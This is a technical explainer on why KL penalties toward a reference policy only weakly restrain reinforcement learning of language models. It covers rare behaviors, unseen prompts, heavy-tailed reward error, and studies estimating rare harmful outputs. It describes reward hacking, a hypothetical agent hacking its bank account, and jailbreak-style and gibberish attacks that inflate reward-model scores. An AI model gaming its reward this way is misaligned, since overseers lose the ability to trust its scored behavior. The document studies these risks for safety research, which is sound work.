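# Limits of KL anchoring: rare behaviors of the reference policy and unseen prompts

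## What a KL anchor is and the two arguments against relying on it

A KL anchor is a penalty or limit that keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use anchors because the reward never exactly matches what they want, and training hard on a flawed reward tends to produce odd or harmful behavior that scores well. They hope an anchor will keep the model near one whose behavior people already know. There are two arguments that this restraint is weaker than it looks, one about behavior that the earlier model shows very rarely and the other about prompts that never came up in training.

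### Prompts, policies and rewards

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and produces another, called the response. It gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and the user sees a sample. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a rule that assigns these probabilities a policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes a language model as a policy that produces a response to a prompt, after which a reward function scores the response.

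Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions by imitating good examples (supervised fine-tuning). They keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference policy and use reinforcement learning to change a second copy, the trained policy, so that its responses score higher.

The scores come from a stand-in for human judgement. This can be a reward model, which is a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, or a verifier, which is a program that checks the response, for instance by running submitted code against tests. Either can be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit, and calls such wrong but accepted responses hacks. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the general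 situation as U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward that the optimizer receives, V is the true utility, meaning what the designers want, and X is the error. Nobody observes V directly during training.

### The objective and a KL computed by hand

Write π for the trained policy, ρ for the reference policy and r for the proxy reward. For a single prompt x, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = sum over responses y of π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

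In words: draw responses from the trained policy, take the log of how much more likely each one is under the trained policy than under the reference, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The anchored objective is then

maximize, averaged over training prompts x: (expected r) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes how a training run estimates this objective by sampling responses to a finite list of prompts and averaging their rewards and log ratios.

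A small example shows the sizes involved. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and only two responses are possible, an honest one and a flattering one. The reference gives the honest response 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%. After training, the split is 50/50. The KL divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

Honest responses have become less likely, so their term is negative. Flattering responses are now five times as likely, and their positive term is larger. The total is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical.

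*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the standard result that the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reward model mistakenly scores flattery at 1 and honesty at 0, then with β = 1 the probability of flattery rises from 10% in the reference policy to about 23%, at a divergence of 0.07 nats. With β = 0.2 it rises to 94%, at 1.96 nats.

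A KL budget replaces the penalty with a limit, so the policy maximizes expected reward while keeping KL below a set number of nats. In this example the two methods give the same set of policies, since each β corresponds to some budget, but they respond differently when the reward changes scale. If the reward gap is ten times larger and β stays at 1, the penalized policy flatters more than 99.9% of the time, while a budget of 0.511 nats still limits flattery to 50%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ran into this problem in practice. Once their agent found a strategy with high enough reward, a fixed penalty was too small to restrain it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept it from learning at all. They switched to a hard budget for each episode.

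### Why the direction of the divergence looks like a safeguard

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. The anchor uses KL(π ‖ ρ), which averages over the trained policy's own outputs. If the reference gave the flattering response a probability of exactly zero and the trained policy produced it even once in a million samples, the divergence would be infinite, because the ratio inside the logarithm would have a zero denominator. Dropping a behavior adds much less. In the example, a policy that stopped flattering altogether would have a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Under the opposite order, KL(ρ ‖ π), dropping a behavior would make the divergence infinite, while adding a new one would increase it only slightly.

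The main reason for thinking of the anchor as a safety measure is that an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues, who criticize how developers use the anchor, accept this point. By contrast, a measure based only on absolute changes in probability would barely change if an outcome's probability rose from zero to one in a thousand.

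Moya and colleagues bound the divergence for exact gradient ascent on the penalized objective, starting at the reference, with a verifier that gives each response 0 or 1. Under these assumptions, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of responses that the verifier accepted at the start. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can then differ from the reference's own hack probability by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the flattery example, the inequality allows a shift of 0.505, and the real shift was 0.4. The guarantee is useful at small divergences but rules nothing out from 2 nats upward, where the allowed shift reaches 1. With β = 0.05 and half the responses accepted at the start, the bound on the divergence is 10 nats.

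This bound limits hacking only relative to what the reference policy already does, and it applies only to the distribution of prompts over which the training run averaged the KL divergence.

The strict ban on behaviors with zero probability under the reference rarely applies in practice, because, as Zhao notes, neural language models usually give every token in their vocabulary some nonzero probability. Whole responses can therefore be astronomically unlikely without being impossible. Unless the reference probability is exactly zero, the divergence is finite, and the penalty for a behavior grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

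Some developers have stopped using a KL anchor. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized to a predictive base model. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that the 2026 recipes for agents such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no penalty toward a reference, and he argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as a guard against reward hacking and says more recent work sometimes omits it. Whether omitting the anchor speeds up training is a separate question from whether it would have protected those models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls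 KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a bad proxy can push the policy but doesn't improve the proxy.

### From single tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the divergence of a whole response breaks down accordingly. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text so far. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Averaging over the responses that the trained policy writes gives the chain rule:

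KL of the whole response = expected sum, over its tokens, of the KL at each token

Cohen and colleagues rely on this identity for an agent's entire lifetime, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states the same equivalence for any process without discounting, where later steps count as much as earlier ones. Developers also use it to measure divergence. In Lambert's recipe, they sample a response from the trained policy, score every token under both models and add up the differences.

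Small numbers per token therefore add up. A response of 500 tokens with a divergence of 0.02 nats at each has a total divergence of 10 nats, though the per-token average may look like almost no change. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) points to this accumulation as a natural source of broad drift in models that write out long chains of reasoning. The same 10 nats could also fall on a single early token that changes the rest of the response, with none at the other 499. Neither the total nor the per-token average distinguishes the two cases. Cohen and colleagues still advise developers to think in totals, because when they lengthened a conversation and held the total budget fixed, the per-token average fell but the agent's behavior strayed from the reference at least as much as before.

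### The reference is a copy of someone else

The reference policy imitates a trusted policy τ, the people or system whose behavior it learned to predict. Cohen and colleagues assume only that τ reliably avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue.

Supervised training on examples from τ minimizes, up to a constant, KL(τ ‖ ρ), as Lambert's lecture derives. This makes the reference ρ cover whatever the trusted people do, but only lightly discourages it from putting a little probability on things they would never do. Reinforcement learning with an anchor then keeps KL(π ‖ ρ) small. A safety argument needs KL(π ‖ τ), the distance from the trained policy to the people, to be small, and neither stage controls it.

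KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a trained policy π can be close to a reference ρ that is itself close to the trusted people τ, and still be far from τ. Cohen and colleagues give a two-outcome example, shown here with numbers filled in. The trusted people never take some action, but the reference takes it 1% of the time, so KL(τ ‖ ρ) = ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, which would count as an excellent imitation. The trained policy is identical to the reference, so KL(π ‖ ρ) = 0. But KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes takes the action that the people never take.

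This counterexample is mild on its own, because the trained policy is no worse than the reference, which everyone accepted as a starting point. It becomes a problem when the training objective favors increasing that 1%.

### Two arguments, each sufficient without the other

The first argument is that a reference policy trained to imitate people from a limited record must leave some probability on actions they would never take, because the record does not rule those actions out. This is particularly true in situations unlike any in the record. The KL penalty for each such action is therefore finite, so the optimizer can make the action routine and still satisfy the anchor if the proxy reward for it is high enough or the KL budget is large enough.

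More thorough checking would not help. Suppose the developers could enforce a limit of 10 nats separately on every possible prompt, and the reference gives some harmful response with probability one in ten thousand on each. A trained policy that always gives that response has a divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, on every prompt, so it stays within the limit. Cohen and colleagues also limit the maximum divergence over everything the agent could observe, rather than the average over a training set, and their theorem still shows how little this constraint forbids in new situations.

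The second argument is that the objective averages the divergence over training prompts only. Suppose this time that the reference matches the trusted people exactly on every prompt and gives harmful responses a probability of exactly zero. A trained policy could agree with this reference on every training prompt and still respond harmfully to some other prompt. Its divergence on that prompt would be infinite, but the measured divergence would be zero because no training batch contained the prompt.

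This second construction shows only what an anchor permits, not what training produces. The objective does not reward harmful responses to prompts that never appear in training. The worry is that the same weights produce the responses to all prompts, so an update that raises reward on the training prompts also changes responses to other prompts, and the anchor does not measure those changes. How large the changes are, and how often they are bad, is an empirical question.

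The two arguments are not perfectly independent. A reference that perfectly copied the trusted people would exclude everything they never do, but it would still include what they do once in ten thousand times, and an optimizer could amplify that. The first argument requires a proxy that rewards the rare behavior too highly, whereas the second could hold even if the reward were accurate on every training prompt, since that accuracy guarantees nothing about other prompts. Tang and colleagues make a similar separation when they bound the error of a learned reward: one factor measures how far the prompts have shifted, and another measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on a given prompt. Adding training prompts applies the anchor more widely but doesn't change the KL penalty for a rare behavior, while a better reference raises that penalty only on prompts where the KL is computed.

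## What it costs to adopt a behavior the reference rarely shows

How much a KL penalty suppresses a rare behavior depends on how often the reference shows it, how much extra reward it earns, and how large β is. The formula for the optimal policy under the penalty gives the exact amount for any values of these three.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

As noted earlier, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Writing Z for the sum of these products over all responses to a prompt, it is

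π*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

To see that no policy does better, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln[ Z · π*(y) / ρ(y) ], and put the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

expected r − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

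Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability given evidence. The reference is the prior, the probability of each response before it is scored. The factor e^(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is then the reference conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

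The KL penalty preserves variety by keeping responses that score equally in the same proportions as in the reference. Without it, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly.

With a small β, the same reward score counts many times. Since e^(r/β) = (e^r)^(1/β), training at β = 0.05 changes the reference as much as twenty independent judges would if they all gave the same score. But there is only one reward model, so if it overrates a response, the calculation counts that mistake twenty times. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this, because it takes the evidence as given.

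### How reward multiplies the odds

Now split the responses to the prompt into those that show some rare behavior, with total reference probability p, and all the others. Suppose responses with the behavior score D points higher than the rest. Z drops out of the ratio between the two groups, so

odds under the best policy = [p / (1 − p)] · e^(D/β)

Suppose p = 1 in 10,000 and D = 1. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148, and the best policy shows the behavior about 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 22,026 and the policy shows the behavior 69% of the time. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million and the policy shows the behavior in all but about 2 of every 100,000 responses.

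The share rises abruptly as β falls. At β = 0.4 it would be only 0.12%, which someone reading a few hundred samples would probably miss, but it climbs from 10% to 90% as β falls from about 0.14 to 0.09. A developer who finds the policy well behaved at one β therefore has little reason to expect the same at half that value.

Two training runs in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) show how much the scale of the reward matters. In one, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty coefficient of 0.2 and a reward model whose scores mostly lay between −5 and 5, so a gap of two points is enough to multiply the odds by 22,026. In the other, the coefficient was 2 and the scores ran from about −10 to 10, so the same multiplier would take a gap of 20 points, the whole usual range. They called both coefficients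 relatively high.

The formula assumes one score for each group, but real scores vary. When they do, the average of e^(r/β) over each group's responses replaces the single score, and the highest scores dominate that average. Suppose that 99% of the responses showing the rare behavior score 0, like ordinary responses, and 1% score 2. The behavior's average advantage is only 0.02 points. But at β = 0.1, the best policy gives the high-scoring variant 99.8% of the time, although the reference produces it once in a million responses. Evaluators who checked only the behavior's average score would see almost no problem. The next section covers rewards without a ceiling, which make this effect stronger.

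### The KL cost of full and partial adoption

The cost of a behavior in nats does not depend on the reward at all. Consider a policy that always shows the behavior and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions among the responses that show it. Each of those responses is now 1/p times as likely as before, so the log ratio is ln(1/p) every time, and

KL(π ‖ ρ) = ln(1/p)

Any other policy that always shows the behavior has at least as large a KL divergence from the reference. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,026 behavior certain, and 20 nats is enough for a behavior that the reference shows once in about 485 million responses. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds only 2.3 nats. The 10-nat bound calculated earlier from Moya and colleagues' result therefore allows a policy that always shows the 1-in-22,026 behavior.

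Partial adoption is far cheaper. If the policy raises the behavior's probability from p to q and changes nothing else about the proportions, the cost is

KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For p = 1 in 10,000 and q = 1%, the first term is 0.01 · ln(100), or 0.046, and the second is −0.010, so the total is 0.036 nats. The table gives other cases.

| Share of responses with the behavior after training | Cost in nats if the reference shows it once in 10,000 | Cost in nats if the reference shows it once in 1,000,000 |
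|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0059 |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 13.8 |

A hundredfold increase in a behavior's rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1%, produces a KL divergence of 0.036 nats, about half that of the rise in flattery from 10% to 23% in the earlier example. If the behavior is a mild annoyance, 1% may not matter. If it is something like deleting a user's files, the increase means 10,000 incidents instead of 100 over a million conversations, yet a divergence that small would not worry anyone monitoring the run. KL divergence measures how much the distribution has moved and does not account for harm.

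The KL penalty grows most slowly for the first increases in a behavior's probability. For each unit of added probability, the KL divergence grows by the rise in the behavior's log odds so far, which starts at zero. The best policy therefore raises the probability of any behavior with a positive D, however small, until its log odds have risen by D/β, as in the odds formula.

### The switching cost

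The calculation so far treats a response as a single choice, but a language model conditions each token on what it has already written, so many patterns continue once they begin. A reference that almost never answers an English question in French will usually continue in French after a French opening sentence. A policy trained to answer in French therefore diverges from the reference a lot in the opening and very little afterwards, because the reference then predicts the same continuation.

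Suppose an answer has 256 tokens, and the trained policy always starts with an opening token to which the reference gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000. That choice adds 8 nats to the KL divergence. If each of the other 255 tokens adds only 0.01 nats, the total is about 10.6 nats. The average is only 0.04 nats per token, which is too small to show that the policy now always uses a rare opening.

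If the trained policy chose the unusual opening in only 10% of its answers, the switch would add about 0.48 nats to the KL, or less than 0.002 per token when averaged over 256 tokens. The per-token average also falls as answers get longer. With the full 8-nat switch and the same 0.01 nats at every other token, a 2,000-token answer averages 0.014 nats per token, a third of the figure for 256 tokens, even though the switch is just as complete.

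A ceiling on the per-token average therefore becomes looser as answers grow. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 12.8 nats over 256 tokens, enough to make a 1-in-362,000 behavior certain, and 100 nats over 2,000 tokens. A limit on the total does not loosen with length, but harmless drift of 0.01 nats per token uses 20 nats over 2,000 tokens. A limit high enough to allow that drift also allows a switch in a shorter answer, or in a long one that otherwise stays close to the reference. The largest divergence at any single token would reveal the example above, where it is about 200 times the average. It would be less informative if the policy spread the change of direction over a dozen tokens.

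The KL penalty stays small only if the reference continues the pattern once it has started. If the reference kept returning to its usual behavior, the trained policy would have to override it repeatedly, and at 1 nat per token the penalty for a 256-token answer would be 256 nats. A KL anchor is therefore much better at preventing behavior that the reference makes unlikely at every step than behavior that it rarely starts but then continues. Silence is an extreme case of the second kind, and the experiments described later include a simulated teacher that settled into saying nothing.

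Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this structure for measurement in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They needed harmful responses that stayed reasonably likely under a safety-trained model. One of their methods lets an altered, unsafe version of the model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, the next-token distributions are identical, so all of the difference comes from the opening.

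### Removing a behavior

Dropping a behavior adds little KL divergence, as the flattery example showed. If the reference shows the behavior with a small probability p, dropping it adds almost exactly p nats. Dropping a 1-in-10,000 behavior adds 0.0001 nats, while adopting it fully adds about 92,000 times as much. The anchor therefore hardly hinders a developer who wants to remove rare bad outputs.

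Even so, the best policy under a KL penalty never reduces a behavior's probability to zero, because e^(r/β) is positive for any finite reward. With a reward disadvantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the 1-in-10,000 behavior falls to about 1 in 220 million. Reducing it to zero would lower the objective by β times that remaining probability, which is less than a billionth of a point. At such settings, the remaining probability is too low to explain why bad outputs survive training.

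A better explanation is that the optimizer seldom encounters bad responses. Zhao and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, so direct corrections become rarer as bad responses do. In a small demonstration, they trained DistilGPT2 on one prompt with outputs of at most two tokens, so that they could calculate exactly the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The run had no KL penalty, so the anchor cannot have caused the stall.

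Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train a second model to produce low-scoring responses, which the main model then learns to avoid. In the demonstration, this made the bad words much less likely at almost the same average reward. It also improved the trade-off between return and bad outputs in instruction-following models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. Those experiments were small and close to convergence, and they expect their method to do worse when training time is short.

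The same sampling limit helps the developer when the proxy reward overrates a rare behavior. The closed-form optimum assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy, but an optimizer can't directly reinforce a response it has never sampled. In a run that draws 80,000 responses, a 1-in-10,000 behavior will appear about eight times. A 1-in-485-million behavior has less than a 1-in-6,000 chance of appearing at all, even though a KL budget of 20 nats would allow the policy to produce it every time. For extremely rare behaviors, the low chance of sampling them may therefore protect a model more than the KL penalty does.

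That protection is weaker than you would expect from the raw frequencies. Once the optimizer has reinforced a behavior a few times, the policy samples it more often, so the optimizer can reinforce it faster. The policy can also reach the behavior gradually if milder versions are more common and score well too. And since all responses share the same weights, rewarding one response may raise the probability of similar ones that were never sampled. A longer run or a more capable optimizer narrows the gap between the behaviors training reaches and those the formula allows.

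### How rare bad outputs are in real models

These KL penalties depend on p, the probability of the behavior under the reference policy, which is hard to measure for behaviors that developers have already trained against. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 output at least once requires about 30,000 samples from one prompt. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods for estimating the probability of rare events from engineering and statistics.

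Some of this work estimates how often a random prompt triggers a given output when the model always chooses its most likely token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers of one to four layers and single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They sampled about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. The most successful methods drew prompts from a distribution tilted toward the rare output and corrected for the tilt afterwards. The tilted distribution has the same form as π*, a starting probability times an exponential of a score, and Wu and Hilton note that it maximizes the same kind of penalized objective.

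Such searches fail when they find no triggering prompt and return a probability of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe this failure and an opposite one. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations avoids zeros, but it treats parts of those activations as independent when they aren't, and tends to overestimate. Their alternative, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, had lower bias on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. These were again very small transformers.

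Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a similar staged method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' responses. They studied excessively long output in all the models and repetitive output in the open ones, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They warn that their probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in use. The probabilities also can't be converted into the KL needed to adopt the behavior, which depends on how probable a response is given one particular prompt.

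*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers generated 100,000 queries and computed the probability p that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They worked with −ln p, which is also the KL divergence from the model for a policy that always gives that sentence. They found that the lowest value of −ln p among n queries falls roughly as a power of n, so a larger set of prompts will contain some on which a policy can adopt the harmful answer with considerably less KL divergence.

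Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 queries. In 86% of the misuse cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten. They assumed that the later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones, and they counted only one wording of the harmful answer. Other wordings would add to the behavior's probability p, so using the probability of one wording overstates the KL penalty for adopting the behavior.

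Angell and colleagues judged whole responses instead. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it did so at least once for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If one of these models were the reference for further training, the trained model could comply every time with many of these requests at a KL divergence of roughly 9 nats or less.

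An automated judge decided which responses were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one harmful verdict on about 63% of the requests. The figures for requests with a single hit in 10,000 samples are therefore less reliable than those for requests with repeated harmful answers.

To measure smaller probabilities, Angell and colleagues sampled from the altered, unsafe version of each model and weighted every response by how much less likely the original was to write it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They then had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial intent. One request was about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering it harmfully was 5 in a trillion in the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand in the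 most harmful rewording. The minimum KL divergence from the original model needed to always answer harmfully therefore fell from 26 nats to 6.5. The 5-in-a-trillion estimate was too small to check by direct sampling, but when they sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner.

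## When rare outputs carry very large rewards

The odds formula gave the rare behavior a fixed reward advantage, D, so a policy that shows it 1% of the time gains at most 1% of D in average reward. But some rewards have no upper limit, such as a trading agent's profit or a rater's score on an open-ended scale. If one output earns a million times the usual reward, a policy can get a very high average by producing it only rarely. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can be almost useless in this situation, depending on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger.

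### Heavy and light tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. In symbols, e^(ax) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity for every a > 0. Normal and exponential distributions don't meet this condition, so they are light-tailed. Wealth and financial returns have heavy-tailed distributions.

By the formula ln(1/p), a policy that always gets a reward above x has a KL divergence from the reference of at least −ln Pr(X > x), where the probability is under the reference. If that probability is e^(−x), always getting a reward above 10,000 requires at least 10,000 nats. If it is 1/x², the same reward requires only 18.4 nats, and a reward above a million requires 27.6. Under a heavy tail, the minimum KL divergence per point of reward falls toward zero as the rewards get larger.

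### A large gain for almost no KL

Let Q be any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. By Theorem 1, for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) < ε.

The proof constructs P. Choose a constant c and a threshold t much larger than c. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, scale down everything else to make room, and keep the proportions within each group. The mean rises by about c or more, because a probability of nearly c/t has moved to rewards larger than t. The KL follows from the partial-adoption formula with q = c/t, and its main term is

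(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / Pr(X > t) ]

Since c/t is below 1, this is less than (c/t) · [−ln Pr(X > t)]. Under a heavy tail, for any positive a, −ln Pr(X > t) is below a·t for large enough t, so the KL is below a·c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the KL goes to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose the reference gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1, which gives it a mean reward of 2. With c = 100 and t = 10,000, the reference exceeds t once in 100 million responses, and the new policy does so with probability c/t, or 1%. The KL is 0.01 · ln(1,000,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99), or 0.128 nats. Rewards above t average 2t, so the new policy's mean reward is higher by about 200. If t is a million instead, the new policy exceeds it only 0.01% of the time, but the gain is the same and the KL falls to about 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, raising t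 in this way could not make the KL arbitrarily small for a fixed gain.

| Reference's chance of a reward above t | t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | KL in nats | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 200 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 200 |
| e^(−t) | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 |

Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of reward to language models, provided that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text and that the reward depends only on the finished response. Both conditions hold when a reward model scores complete answers. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every response scoring above t by one factor and that of every other response by another. A policy that writes token by token can reproduce the resulting distribution exactly, and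 its total KL is the same by the chain rule. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum for any β.

A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

### Why true utility stays where it was

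Theorem 2 covers light tails. If Q is light-tailed, any limit on KL(P ‖ Q) also limits the mean of P, and that mean returns to Q's as the KL goes to zero. This follows from the identity in the previous section, which implies that, for every β,

expected r ≤ β · (KL + ln Z)

The right-hand side is a finite limit when the tail is light, because Z is then finite for some β, but a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β and the inequality gives no limit. If r is normally distributed under the reference, choosing the best β shows that d nats of KL can move the mean of r by at most √(2d) standard deviations.

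The theorem applies to any quantity attached to a response, including the true utility V. Suppose V is normal under the reference and the proxy's heavy tail comes from the error X. The proxy reward rises by 200 in both examples, but average utility can move by at most 0.51 standard deviations when t = 10,000 and at most 0.06 when t = 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that training gained no true utility. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

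The outcome could be worse if harm is heavy-tailed too. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post by the same researchers, notes that utility could then go to minus infinity as the KL divergence goes to zero. Its hypothetical example is an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth, which gives itself a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation but otherwise behaves almost exactly like the reference policy.

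### When weakening the penalty helps

Theorem 4 is the paper's positive result. If X and V are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U = X + V has a continuous distribution, then average utility under the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The printed theorem omits independence, but the paper's discussion lists it as a requirement.

The formula for π* shows why independence matters. Its weight e^(U/β) equals e^(X/β) · e^(V/β), so if X and V are independent under the reference, the first factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy then reaches the same utility as if the developers had rewarded V directly at the same β, and the error only adds KL without raising utility. If X and V are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.5 the mean of each rises by 2, with a KL of 4 nats. Rewarding V alone would raise utility by the same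 amount with a KL of 2 nats.

Real errors are probably not independent of utility, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and the obvious weaker assumptions don't guarantee that utility keeps rising. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a large error on a mediocre response. They say average utility approaches 0 as the selected scores increase. The limit works out to 1, the top of the mediocre range, but average utility stops rising in either case.

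*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case where the goal V and the error X are dependent. It models optimization as selecting outcomes with a high proxy score, without a KL penalty. When V and X are jointly normal and V varies more than X, V still rises without limit as selection gets stronger, whatever their correlation. The KL-penalized optimum behaves similarly, since it shifts the average of V by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

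That expression can be negative if the error varies more than utility and the reward model tends to overrate worse responses. For example, if utility has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, then at β = 0.5 utility falls by 1 while the proxy rises by 4. So light tails alone don't prevent over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence between error and utility explains why true reward fell under heavy optimization in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 experiments, even though open reward models look light-tailed.

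When the error is heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and the goal can make the outcome worse than in the theorems above. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separately proved that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a harmful example in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting for the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

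### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, though a standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with a light tail. The result on Llama's text matters more because a reference policy doesn't write random tokens.

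Random sampling reveals little about the far tail of the reward distribution, so they also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly, using a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's own text averaged −0.33. Llama's log-probability for the string was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token. A policy that copied Llama 99% of the time and wrote this string the other 1% would have a KL of 0.01 · (1,339.7 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats, and would raise its average score by 0.01 · 2.57, or about 0.026 points. A policy that always answered from the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses would have the same KL.

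This search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and later work found much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning and put its tokens through a fixed scrambling before scoring, so the reward model received nonsense. Two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78 points, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random tokens.

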